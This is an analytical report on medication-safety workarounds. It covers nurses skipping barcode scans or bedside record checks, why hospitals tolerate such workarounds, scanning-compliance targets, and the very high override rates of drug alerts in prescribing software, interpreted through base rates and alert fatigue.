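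Van der Veen and colleagues suggest that nurses under pressure leave out time-consuming steps such as scanning. Nurses in Norway told researchers something similar. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better?* (2021) summarizes a study in which researchers watched 44 nurses on two wards there. The nurses tended to abandon scanning when the ward was busy because they felt it slowed them down. Scanning may take less time than they thought. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards, one with scanning and one without, and drug rounds appeared to take about as long on both. But a comparison of only two wards could easily have missed a difference.

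The staffing result has a weakness too, because some of the apparent effect of staffing could be an effect of the hospital. Average staffing ranged from four patients per nurse in one hospital to seven in another, and each hospital had different software. The analysis allowed for differences between wards and between nurses, but that may not have removed the hospital's effect. The number of drugs per patient also made no significant difference to workarounds, although one might expect more workarounds for patients with more drugs to take if workload in general were the cause.

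The evening result probably reflects staffing in part, since the odds ratio fell from 8.79 to 3.60 after adjustment. The rest could be due to busy evenings, as van der Veen and colleagues suggest, or to sleeping patients, whom nurses elsewhere were reluctant to wake for a scan. The afternoon result is less certain because, before adjustment for other factors, workarounds were slightly less common in the afternoon than in the morning.

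They also report more workarounds on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays than on Sundays, which they attribute to Sunday being quiet. But in the published counts, Sunday has the highest share of workarounds of any day, at 70 percent. The daily counts also add up to 110 fewer doses than the study included. These discrepancies make the comparison between days poor evidence about workload.

Nurses with at least two years' experience used workarounds about as often as newer nurses, so training aimed only at new staff would miss most of them.

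Van der Veen and colleagues also found no significant association with the share of barcoded drugs, and conclude that the hospitals' efforts to label drugs seem sufficient. The data can't support that conclusion. The share of barcoded drugs matched the type of hospital, and only one of the four was a teaching hospital, so the analysis in effect compared one hospital with three. The confidence interval runs from about half the odds to three times the odds, so missing barcodes could still have a large effect.

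Some other findings suggest they do matter. Workarounds were more common for drugs that patients don't swallow. Van der Veen and colleagues point out that a vial of powder may have a barcode while the infusion bag the nurse mixes it into has none. Patients often apply creams and use inhalers themselves, so nurses may forget to scan those.

### Did the workarounds cause the errors?

Omissions, meaning doses that a patient should have received but didn't, made up 78 percent of the errors in the Dutch study. Drugs that no one had ordered made up 8 percent and wrong doses 6 percent. The large share of omissions matters because a nurse who doesn't give a drug may have no reason to scan it. If the observers counted the missed dose as an error and the missing scan as a workaround, the odds ratio would rise even if skipping scans were harmless.

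Skipping a scan could also lead a nurse to omit a drug. In three of the hospitals, the software kept a patient's record selected until the nurse had given every drug due in that round. A nurse who worked without scanning might not notice that a drug was still due.

Busy shifts are another possible explanation. A nurse with seven patients may skip scans and also forget doses, without one causing the other. The protocol planned to adjust for the hospital, ward type, day, time of round, type of drug, route and number of drugs per patient. It did not list the number of patients per nurse, which turned out to be the strongest predictor of workarounds. If the published analysis followed this plan, understaffing probably explains part of the 3.06 association.

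The Rotterdam study by Jessurun and colleagues allows a rough check because it compared scanned and unscanned drugs after the new system arrived. Errors occurred in 13.0 percent of the 911 scanned doses and 19.5 percent of the 719 unscanned ones. Only 3 scanned doses were omissions, compared with 30 unscanned ones. Without the omissions, the error rates are about 12.7 and 16.0 percent, so omissions account for roughly half the gap. The remaining difference could be due to chance.

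A scan can detect an unordered drug, the wrong form of a drug and some wrong doses. Jessurun and colleagues found 58 errors of these types among the unscanned doses and 23 among the scanned ones, even though there were fewer unscanned doses. Errors in technique and handling that a scan can't detect, such as injecting a drug too fast or failing to shake a bottle, were no more common among unscanned doses. If busy shifts were the whole explanation, these errors should have been more common too. All five potentially harmful errors involved unscanned drugs.

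This comparison may wrongly count some scanned drugs as unscanned, because a nurse who scans an unordered drug and gives it despite the alert may have to record it by hand. Jessurun and colleagues also made the comparison after the fact and did not adjust it for differences between the drugs. Still, the pattern is consistent with scanning preventing some of the errors it was designed to catch. Skipping a scan probably raises the risk of an error, but by less than the odds ratio of 3.06 suggests.

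### What logs miss

A hospital's scanning log would have shown only some of the workarounds that the Dutch observers saw. A dose that the nurse never scanned leaves a gap in the log, but a scan of a copied wristband counts as correct and raises the hospital's compliance rate. Drugs that a nurse scans in advance for several patients also look normal in the log.

Official procedures can also make the record wrong. At one of the Dutch hospitals, if a patient was asleep or away, nurses were supposed to leave the drugs at the bedside, register them as given, and check at 2 a.m.

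In the American hospitals, nurses overrode 10.3 percent of drug scans, far below the Dutch figure of 62.7 percent. The hospitals, software and definitions all differed, so the gap does not show how much logs undercount workarounds. Measuring the undercount would require both observations and logs of the same doses.

Observers also miss some workarounds. In the Norwegian study, nurses failed to scan 29 percent of drugs and 20 percent of wristbands while someone was watching, and one admitted that she scanned during the observation but did not do so regularly. Van der Veen and colleagues think that being observed usually has little effect on behaviour, but accept that their observers may have missed some workarounds.

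### The 95 percent target

American hospitals have a reason to care about their scanning logs, because the Leapfrog Group has a standard for barcode scanning. *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey Scoring Algorithms* (2026) requires a hospital to have scanning in all the relevant units, and nurses there must scan both the patient and the drug for 95 percent of doses. The software must give five kinds of warning, and the hospital must have at least six of eight measures for understanding and reducing workarounds. The share of graded hospitals that met the standard rose from 47 percent in 2018 to 93 percent in 2025, according to *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026).

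A hospital probably can't reach 95 percent without replacing dead batteries and torn wristbands, so the target gives managers a reason to fix such obstacles to scanning. But scanning a copy of a patient's wristband raises the percentage as much as scanning the wristband itself. The *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026) also asks hospitals to count only "scannable" doses, so a drug that arrives without a barcode presumably doesn't lower the score, even though the nurse has to give it without the barcode check.

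The eight measures are meant to address workarounds and include spare equipment, a help desk and a committee that reviews scanning data. Only one requires the hospital to watch nurses using the scanners. A hospital that reaches 95 percent in every unit gets automatic credit for two of the eight, which concern projects to improve scanning. It then needs only four of the other six, so it can meet the standard without watching nurses scan.

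The target could encourage nurses to scan copies of wristbands, because overriding a failed scan lowers the hospital's percentage and scanning a copy does not. The rise to 93 percent is no evidence that this has happened, but it is also weak evidence that workarounds have become rare. Patient Safety Solutions recommends observing nurses at work and asking them, without any threat of punishment, whether they would have done the same thing unobserved. Even a small audit could show whether a hospital's high score comes from scanning actual wristbands rather than copies.

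### Where research is thin

Evidence is short even though there are many studies of barcode scanning. In October 2026, Scan4Safety, the scanning program of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), announced a map of 229 studies of barcode scanning in health care published between 2016 and 2026 (*New evidence and gap map shows where research on barcode scanning*). The map covers uses such as tracking blood and specimens as well as giving drugs. It shows which topics researchers have studied but does not assess whether scanning works, so the number of studies is little evidence of a benefit at the bedside.

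The results Scan4Safety publicizes in *The evidence* are mostly about other uses of scanning. A hospital group in Leeds cut the average time for a product recall from more than eight days to less than 35 minutes, and one in Liverpool reduced its internal dispensing errors by 90 percent. None of the listed results compares how often nurses made errors giving drugs before and after scanning was introduced.

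Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study partly to fill this gap. They planned to observe about 1,200 doses at each of three NHS hospital organizations, count the errors and workarounds, and match their observations with the alerts in the log. They wanted to find out how well the log identifies errors that scanning prevented, and whether workarounds are associated with errors in British hospitals too.

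It would not show whether reducing nurses' workload reduces workarounds, so van der Veen and colleagues propose trials in which some wards have pharmacy technicians whose only job is to give drugs. They expect the technicians to be more comfortable with the technology, but warn that technicians could be expensive and would know less about the patients.

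## Why two Australian hospitals tolerated workarounds

Nurses in the Dutch hospitals used a workaround for more than half of their doses, so anyone who followed a few drug rounds would have noticed. To find out why hospitals let workarounds continue, Debono and colleagues watched nurses give drugs at two Australian teaching hospitals and asked how they felt about departing from the rules. The title of their study, *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), is a phrase nurses used before describing a workaround.

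### Six wards, 91 shifts and a map of the procedure

Both hospitals had begun introducing electronic medication records six years before the study. The prescribed check required nurses to wheel a laptop on a cart to each bedside, compare the patient and the drug with the record on the screen, and sign for the dose once the patient had taken it. The check didn't depend on a barcode scanner.

One researcher observed all or part of 91 shifts on six wards, including nights and weekends. The 113 participants were 106 nurses and seven people who had helped to introduce or support the record systems. The team held 46 interviews and seven focus groups. For each hospital, they mapped the prescribed steps using its written policies, its training sessions and advice from the staff who had introduced the system. When a nurse departed from these steps, the researcher asked why, to help decide whether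 it was a workaround.

The evidence from Debono and colleagues is about how nurses explained what they did. They did not measure errors. They also do not report what share of doses involved a workaround, so their results can't be compared with the Dutch percentages.

The paper does not date the fieldwork, but Debono's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Learning the rules of the game*, appears to describe the same observations, and the ethics approval number suggests that they began around 2010. The carts and software in the study are therefore more than ten years old.

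### An alert beside the patient's name

Both record systems displayed an alert when a dose was overdue. At one hospital, which the researchers call Hospital A, a clock appeared beside the patient's name as soon as anyone opened the ward list. A staffing book, and on some wards a whiteboard in the main office, listed each nurse's patients, so colleagues could easily work out who was running late. Managers rarely reprimanded anyone for late doses, but nurses expected others to think they were lazy or not coping, and one recalled being "beside myself" on seeing the clock.

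In an earlier paper from the same project, *Applying the Theoretical Domains Framework to identify barriers and targeted interventions*, Debono, Taylor and colleagues (2017) quote a nurse who had a similar reaction. By nine in the morning, the nurse had reached only the second patient, with clocks showing beside four others, and felt "a sense of failure."

At Hospital B, the alert appeared only after someone opened the patient's record. Nurses there generally treated it as a reminder. One liked it because it also drew attention to drugs the ward had run out of.

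The difference in display may not be the only reason nurses at the two hospitals felt differently about the alert. Hospital A assigned each patient to one nurse for the shift, while at Hospital B a team of nurses shared a group of patients, so a late dose was less clearly any one person's fault. With only two hospitals, we can't separate the effect of the display from that of the staffing. But both differences made the alert easier to connect with a particular nurse at Hospital A, where it caused more distress.

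Some nurses cleared the alert without giving the drug. The system let them record a dose as given, withheld, delayed or not given, and they marked doses more than an hour overdue as "delayed." This override was accurate, but it removed the warning from the ward list while the patient still needed the drug. Unless the nurse had entered the real reason, someone reading the record later would also struggle to tell whether the dose was delayed for a medical reason or because the nurse was busy.

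Other nurses avoided lateness by giving drugs early and signing for them at the scheduled time. Until they signed, the record showed the dose as still due, so they told colleagues informally that the patient had already had it. Some prepared drugs for several patients at once and lined up the cups, with bed numbers written on alcohol wipes. The staff who supported the record systems knew that signing times did not always match events on the ward, and that they had to infer what had happened.

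### The cart outside the isolation room

The researcher repeatedly saw nurses leave the cart at the door when a patient was infectious or had a weakened immune system. One nurse explained that taking the cart in could spread MRSA and VRE, bacteria that resist common antibiotics, but leaving it outside meant she could not check the five rights against the record at the bedside.

The hospitals' own rules created this conflict. The medication policy called for the record at the bedside, while the infection policy called for staff to leave equipment in the isolation room or clean it when they took it out. According to the 2017 paper, the hospitals had too few carts to keep one in each isolation room, and the carts were slow and difficult to disinfect. On busy mornings there were not enough carts for every nurse.

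Nurses who left the cart outside needed another way to bring the order into the room. Some wrote the drug names on paper or labeled the cups. Others memorized the record, or printed it and threw the printout away before leaving the room. Sometimes a colleague stood at the door and read the record aloud, particularly for controlled drugs such as strong opioids. Debono and colleagues call these secondary workarounds because each one deals with a problem caused by an earlier workaround.

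Some of these substitutes are probably much safer than others. Having a colleague read from the current record keeps most of the check in place. A printout can go out of date, and at Hospital B doctors could change an order while a nurse was giving the drug. Memory offers the least protection, especially when a patient takes many drugs. Nobody counted infections or medication errors, so the study can't show whether nurses were right to leave the cart outside.

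Better equipment could have made the choice unnecessary. Debono, Taylor and colleagues propose handheld devices that staff can clean easily or put in disposable covers. But they cite a study in which nurses preferred a small tablet to a cart, then found the tablet too small and signed for drugs at a desktop computer.

### How tolerance develops

Workarounds let the wards get through their work with the staff and equipment they had. For example, certain drugs required two nurses to go to the bedside together. One nurse argued that if they did this for every intravenous drug, patients would die because they wouldn't get the rest of their medication. This is surely an exaggeration, but nurses also described a ward where staff often worked through breaks and stayed late because they avoided workarounds. A manager who enforced the full procedure would see late drugs and tired staff within days,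 but any reduction in errors would be much harder to see.

The same workarounds hide faults from the people who could fix them. The software at Hospital A logged users out after less than ten minutes and discarded unsaved work, so some nurses signed for drugs before giving them. The resulting record looked normal, which hid the fact that the logout time was too short. Some scheduled drug times clashed with meals, and nurses who gave a drug at a better time but signed for it later hid that fault too. Nurses also left broken carts in a corridor without reporting them, which left fewer carts available and gave more nurses a reason to work without one.

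Workarounds can also improve a nurse's reputation. Participants praised the resourcefulness and resilience of colleagues who found ways around the system. When a colleague signed as a witness without watching her give a drug, one nurse took it as a sign of trust and "a kind of validation." In the 2014 thesis, Debono concludes that nurses used workarounds largely to be a "good nurse," or to look like one, by being efficient, safe, attentive to patients and helpful to the team. Temporary staff copied the habits of whichever ward they were on. Junior nurses felt it wasn't their place to ask a senior nurse to take the cart to the bedside.

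However, nurses expected to take the blame if a workaround went wrong. They said that management tacitly expected them to break some policies and "turned a blind eye," but would not support them after an incident. One policy allowed only permanent staff to hold "the keys," presumably to the locked drug cupboard. When the hospital was short of staff, it sometimes put a temporary nurse in charge of a ward, and that nurse had to hold the keys. One temporary nurse expected to be "hung out to dry" for knowingly breaking the rule if anything happened.

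These are nurses' beliefs about their managers. The only other participants were specialists in the record systems, and Debono and colleagues describe no incident in which a hospital abandoned a nurse. But the fear was plausible, since prosecutors in Tennessee later brought criminal charges against a nurse over a fatal medication error.

The fear also makes workarounds harder to find. One participant said in an interview that they never used workarounds, although the researcher had seen them do so. The same participant later agreed in a group discussion that workarounds were a normal part of the job. Managers may therefore get false answers if they ask nurses about workarounds in private, and can sincerely claim not to know about them if they never ask.

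### First-order problem solving

Hospital staff often don't report obstacles, even ones that involve no rule-breaking. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) analyzed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals. It uses the term "first-order problem solving" for getting past an obstacle to continue a task without addressing the obstacle's cause. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, including extra sets for her colleagues. This left the other unit with less linen, and nobody responsible for the supply learned that it had run short.

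The researchers recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were problems such as missing supplies, missing information or broken equipment, and 28 were errors. For 93 percent of the problems, nurses did only what they needed to continue caring for the patient. They also addressed the cause for the other 7 percent, though the researchers counted any attempt to draw attention to the problem, such as mentioning it to a manager, as doing so.

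Tucker and Edmondson chose eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is an unlikely explanation. The nurses were not lazy either, since nine out of ten of those they followed for a whole shift stayed late to finish their work, by an average of 45 minutes and without extra pay. The sample was small, though, and about a third of the observation time came from the one hospital they had not chosen for its reputation.

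They blame the lack of reporting on three things that hospitals usually consider strengths. Nurses learn to take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong in front of them. Units have no more staff than they need, which leaves little time to investigate causes. Nurses also have the autonomy to run their units without a manager close by, so nobody with authority over other departments is there to hear about problems.

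A quick fix removes the obstacle and gives the nurse the satisfaction of having helped a patient, but it takes time the nurse could have spent pursuing the cause, so the same obstacle returns. Nurses who do speak up may find that nothing changes. One said her colleagues used to suggest improvements but "now no one bothers trying." Of the twelve nurses the researchers interviewed, 70 percent thought their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions themselves.

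Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002), an article about Tucker's research, describes a workaround closer to safety technology than fetching linen. Security tags kept falling off newborns' ankles, and nurses searched the nursery for the tags each time. The searches kept the security system in use but didn't stop the tags from falling off.

The Australian findings fit this pattern, but a nurse who reports that the two-nurse check is impractical more or less has to admit to skipping it, while reporting missing linen requires no such admission. If nurses called attention to only 7 percent of ordinary problems, they probably report an even smaller share of the obstacles that lead them to break safety rules.

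### Normalization of deviance

Another explanation comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. The rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets were not supposed to erode in flight. When they did on earlier missions, engineers studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and flights continued. Each safe return made the next case of erosion seem less alarming. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the rules because nothing bad has followed.

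Parts of the Australian study match this description. Some nurses spoke matter-of-factly about their shortcuts, as something the ward had worked out along with the software's bugs. On some units, leaving the cart behind was acceptable, particularly for senior nurses. New staff learned the local shortcuts from people who had used them for years, apparently without disaster.

But many of the nurses did not consider their workarounds acceptable. They lowered their voices, called the practices "dodgy" or "naughty," and worried about being caught. The people in Vaughan's account mostly believed they were following proper procedure, and they discussed the damaged seals in formal reviews, so a later investigator could trace NASA's reasoning through its documents. Because the nurses knew they were breaking the rules and generally left no record of it, a hospital would have little evidence of when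 they stopped taking the cart into the room.

Vaughan's idea may describe the managers better than the nurses, if years without a serious incident convinced the managers that the wards were safe enough. The study has too little evidence from managers to test this.

### Exhaustion and workarounds

Debono and colleagues argue that workarounds and burnout reinforce each other. In their account, nurses find it stressful to choose between following the rules and helping the patient, the stress contributes to burnout, and burned-out nurses use more workarounds. They did not measure burnout, and the evidence from other studies is stronger for some parts of this cycle than for others.

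The best evidence is that exhaustion leads to workarounds. Halbesleben, in *Linking Health Care Workarounds and Burnout to Patient and Worker Safety*, surveyed 575 nurses at five hospitals three times, six months apart. Nurses who were more exhausted in one survey tended to report bypassing safety rules more often in the next. Those who bypassed rules more often went on to report more injuries to themselves, such as needlesticks and back pain. The order of events makes it less likely that the injuries caused the workarounds, but understaffing could still cause the exhaustion, the workarounds and the injuries.

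Burned-out nurses did not report more medication errors, although Halbesleben had also expected them to. The correlations were 0.02 and 0.04, so near zero that he dropped the question from the third survey. They may be low partly because nurses can't report errors they never noticed. The results support a link between workarounds and harm to nurses, but not the idea that burnout harms patients through medication errors.

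Management may affect exhaustion too. Mansour and Tremblay (2019), in *How can we decrease burnout and safety workaround behaviors*, surveyed 562 health workers in Quebec, mostly nurses, about whether their employer took their psychological health seriously. Workers who rated their employer poorly used workarounds more often, and physical fatigue, mental weariness and emotional exhaustion helped explain the link.

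ECRI's *Satisfaction with Processes Reduces Workaround Use among Emotionally Exhausted Nurses* (2013) summarizes a survey at two hospitals in the American Midwest. Emotionally exhausted nurses used more workarounds when giving drugs, but the link was weaker among those who were satisfied with the process for giving them. Another survey, *Emotional exhaustion and workarounds in acute care*, linked a better physical environment directly to fewer workarounds, although the researchers had expected exhaustion to explain the connection. If these associations are causal, a hospital could reduce workarounds by improving its equipment and procedures, even if its nurses stayed as tired as before.

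### The managers' side

Improvements cost money, and the savings may not appear in the hospital's budget. Tucker and Edmondson found that nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have prevented. They estimate that a 200-bed hospital loses $256,000 a year in nursing time, assuming nurses lose 8 percent of a shift. Thirty-three minutes is closer to 7 percent, which would make the figure about $220,000. *Designed for Workarounds*, a later study of two hospitals, gives a higher estimate of at least 10 percent of staff time.

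Saving half an hour of a nurse's time doesn't save the hospital half an hour's pay if the nurse is on a fixed shift. Many nurses also made up the lost time by working through lunch or staying late without pay, so the hospital never bore part of the cost. The manager would have to find money for new carts or more staff to save time that nurses were already giving for free. Tucker and Edmondson reply that hospitals pay later, when worn-out nurses leave. They also describe a patient who spent an extra night in intensive care because a drug arrived late, which is expensive for a hospital that receives a fixed payment for each type of treatment.

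Strict enforcement can also harm patients. For example, a drug order may have expired when the patient clearly still needs the drug and no doctor is on the ward to renew it. Nurses told Debono and colleagues that in this situation they could harm the patient by following the rule or themselves by breaking it. A manager who disciplined every such breach would discourage useful workarounds along with careless ones, but openly permitting them would mean authorizing nurses to give drugs without a valid order. Managers who ignore the breaches avoid both decisions but leave nurses to bear the risk.

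Managers can't abolish every awkward rule. Legislation governed the two-nurse procedure for controlled drugs, for example. Hospitals may have more freedom with other drugs, and Debono and colleagues suggest dropping checks that have little value. They cite research indicating that a second nurse at the bedside adds little safety unless the two nurses check independently. They also admit that hospitals find it very hard to abandon a precaution once staff believe in it.

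For the rules that remain, they propose a traffic-light system adapted from one that hospitals use for prescribing antibiotics. Nurses could work around a green policy when this benefited the patient, would need guidance from a senior colleague to depart from an orange one, and could never work around a red one. Nurses would at least not have to guess which breaches their managers would forgive. Nobody appears to have tested the system on workarounds, and a hospital might do better to rewrite a policy than to label it green.

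There is some evidence that hospitals should distinguish between types of workarounds. *When do Workarounds Help or Hurt Patient Outcomes?* (Tucker, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 4,000 nurses at 63 hospitals. On units where missing supplies and similar failures were rare, more workarounds were associated with more pressure injuries, which are sores caused by lying too long in one position. The researchers suggest that workarounds are more likely to be harmful when nurses use them to avoid a procedure than when they use them to get past an obstacle. This is only an association, and pressure injuries are not medication errors. But it gives managers a reason to remove obstacles first, because any workarounds that persist are then easier to recognize as avoidance.

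### Sending managers to look for problems

Tucker and Edmondson observed that managers learned about more problems when they were present on a unit, so it seems that hospitals should send managers to the wards to ask nurses what gets in their way and fix it. In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) tested this approach in a randomized trial of an 18-month program. Senior managers watched frontline work, asked staff for ideas and worked with them on solutions.

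Fierce Healthcare's *"Management By Walking Around" may hurt outcomes* reports that researchers studied 56 work areas at 20 hospitals with a management-by-walking-around program and 138 work areas at 48 hospitals without one, comparing how nurses' perceptions of improvement changed. On average, the program made those perceptions worse.

One possible reason is that managers asked to hear about more problems than they could solve. Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* advises hospitals to act on problems they already know about rather than collect large numbers of safety reports they can't act on. This fits the complaint of the nurse whose colleagues had stopped making suggestions. If a manager visits, listens and changes nothing, nurses learn that reporting is a waste of time and may be less willing to speak up than if nobody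 had asked.

The trial measured nurses' opinions, so we can't tell from it whether they used fewer workarounds where managers did fix things. In the Australian project, nurses on one unit said fewer tasks competed with the medication round after the hospital moved it to a different time, but Debono, Taylor and colleagues don't report whether those nurses then took the cart to the bedside more often. A hospital could find out by counting how often nurses do this for a few weeks before and after such a change, which would cost far less than an 18-month program.

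## Overridden drug alerts in prescribing software

Unlike the Australian nurses, who generally left no record of their workarounds, doctors who bypass a warning in prescribing software usually leave one, because the software logs each use of its override button. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at a 1,306-bed hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, received 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023 and overrode 98.9 percent of them.

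These alerts, unlike the overdue-dose clocks at Hospital A, require the prescriber to respond before continuing with the order. An override rate of 98.9 percent could mean either that doctors ignore good warnings or that the software gives bad ones.

### How the software generates alerts

A doctor using prescribing software picks a drug, dose and schedule. The software looks the drug up in a database, often one the hospital bought from a specialist company, and compares the order with the patient's record. If the order breaks one of the database's rules, the software shows an alert. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it or override the alert, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list.

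For interaction alerts, the database lists pairs of drugs that may be harmful together, and the software checks each new drug against everything the patient is already taking. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the alert describes the interaction and its possible effects. It often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping one of the drugs. For dose alerts, the software compares the dose with a limit, which may be lower if the patient's kidneys work poorly.

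Few allergy alerts involve the drug on the patient's allergy list. At the Alabama hospital, only 9.7 percent did. Another 65.8 percent involved a different drug in the same class, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. The remaining 24.5 percent involved more loosely related drugs, such as furosemide, a diuretic, for a patient allergic to the antibiotic Bactrim. Many of the recorded allergies were actually side effects. Nausea was the third most common reaction in the overridden alerts, after itching and rash.

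The software can also issue warnings that don't fit what a doctor is doing. In six intensive care units in Boston, doctors who switched a patient from one blood thinner to another got a warning about combining the two, because the software still counted the old drug as active.

### Why vendors and hospitals accept so many alerts

Interaction checking is easy to add to a record system because companies sell ready-made lists of drug pairs. The US government also made these checks a condition of the payments it offered hospitals and doctors for adopting electronic records. But the listed interactions may not be well supported. Malone (2023), reporting on a project to tailor interaction alerts to individual patients, explains that the evidence for most interactions consists of case reports and theory about how the drugs behave in the body.

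A vendor that leaves out doubtful drug pairs risks blame if one of them injures a patient, but it is unlikely to be sued over an unnecessary alert. Hospitals have much the same incentive to keep the alerts, and the doctors who lose time to them usually don't choose the settings.

Reducing the number of alerts also takes local work, which a hospital can lose when it changes software. The Boston hospital had spent years refining the alerts in a system it built itself. After it moved to a commercial system in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, probably in part because it lost these refinements. Another likely reason is that the new system displayed alerts when doctors signed an order, not when they first entered it.

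*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of doctors and pharmacists at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany evaluated the prescribing software's 19 types of check before launch. The team allowed four to interrupt prescribers, made three available only when a prescriber pressed a button, and switched off the other 12.

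### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even fairly accurate software will produce mostly false alarms if dangerous orders are rare. Suppose doctors enter 10,000 orders, of which 50 are dangerous. The software flags 45 of the dangerous orders (90 percent) and 995 of the safe ones (10 percent).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe orders | 995 | 8,955 | 9,950 |
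| **All orders** | **1,040** | **8,960** | **10,000** |

Only 45 of the 1,040 alerts concern a dangerous order, so doctors see about 22 false alarms for each real one. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem because the low share of dangerous orders (the base rate) matters more than how well the software detects them.

If the software caught all 50 dangerous orders, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 4.8 percent. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 8.3 percent. For half of the alerts to be real, the software could flag no more than about 45 of the 9,950 safe orders, or fewer than one in 200.

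These numbers are invented, but some hospitals have similar ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports 39,286 alerts for 374,133 orders (10.5 percent). Reviewers checked 382 of the alerts against patients' records and considered 7.3 percent clinically relevant. They had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher.

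The German hospital still got many irrelevant alerts after switching off most of the checks. Its software produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists examined 647 of them, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. They judged 535 to be factually sound but only 105 to matter for the patient. For example, taking candesartan with spironolactone can raise potassium to a dangerous level, but the pharmacists rated an alert about this combination as irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

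Bauer and colleagues divide the 105 relevant alerts by all 1,799 and get 5.8 percent. This is too pessimistic, because the pharmacists did not assess 1,152 of the alerts, and some of those may have been relevant. Of the alerts they did assess, 16 percent were relevant.

### Override rates since 2006

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies in which clinicians had overridden between 49 and 96 percent of drug alerts, according to *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*. The rates don't seem to have fallen much since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital where doctors overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts, and notes that rates in other studies had stayed high for 20 years.

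*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimates an average override rate of 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. The higher Alabama rate of 98.9 percent is for allergy alerts, so the difference is not evidence that doctors are becoming less careful.

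A common explanation for these rates is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. Van der Sijs defined it as a mental state in which alerts have taken so much time and energy that doctors may override relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. The equivalent in people who approve an AI agent's actions is called approval fatigue.

Researchers mention alert fatigue far more often than they measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 earlier reviews and found only one that specified a measure, which was the number of alerts. They propose looking for a lasting fall from an earlier baseline in the share of alerts that doctors handle appropriately. A single override rate can't show such a fall because it covers only one period and doesn't distinguish appropriate responses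 from inappropriate ones.

Ray and colleagues also suggest a rough test. Doctors who are too fatigued to tell alerts apart would override all kinds at about the same rate. The Alabama results fit this pattern. Prescribers overrode 98.5 percent of alerts that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction, such as anaphylaxis, and 98.9 percent of the others.

The reasons physicians gave for overriding alerts are weak evidence of whether they had thought about the alerts. The most common, at 42.8 percent, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions." Physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often see a false alert coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. O'Sullivan and colleagues make a similar criticism of "Will monitor," the most common reason they report for overriding interaction alerts, because the phrase doesn't show whether the doctor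 was tired of alerts or had a plan.

### When an override is the right response

In the invented example, a perfect doctor would cancel the 45 dangerous orders and override the other 995 alerts, for an override rate of 96 percent. A doctor who closed every alert unread would have a rate of 100 percent and let through all 45 dangerous orders. A manager who saw only these two rates might think the doctors were about equally careless. A third doctor with a rate of 80 percent might look safest, but would have cancelled or changed at least 163 safe orders.

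A 2014 study by Nanji and colleagues examined how often prescribers overrode outpatient drug alerts and whether those overrides were appropriate. HealthExec's *Study* reports that prescribers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53 percent. National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that, on average, 53 percent of the overrides were appropriate, which matches the override rate only by coincidence.

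The average combines very different kinds of alert. Doctors overrode 78 percent of the alerts about patients with poor kidney function, and only 12 percent of those overrides were appropriate. For allergy alerts, 92 percent of overrides were appropriate. Doctors also overrode 85 percent of the suggestions to switch to a drug on the formulary, the list of drugs that a hospital or insurer prefers. Rejecting such a suggestion may cost money, but it seldom puts a patient in danger.

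Results for hospital inpatients are similar. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, reviewers considered 98 percent of duplicate-drug alert overrides and 96.5 percent of allergy alert overrides appropriate, but only 2.2 percent of kidney alert overrides. A hospital that wanted fewer alerts could start by cutting duplicate-drug and allergy alerts, while kidney alerts seem to deserve more attention than they get.

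The type of alert is not always a reliable guide to whether an override is appropriate, though, because alerts of the same type can differ greatly in quality between systems. In the Boston intensive care units, most overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate. The commercial software there, unlike the hospital's older system, warned about orders for potassium and magnesium, and these warnings made up about half of the overridden kidney alerts.

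The standard for an appropriate override also varies. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to more than 90 percent across studies. Some of this gap must come from which alerts reviewers chose to examine. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices, reviewers considered 68.2 percent of 496 overrides appropriate, but the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Many of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to a sharp fall in blood pressure.

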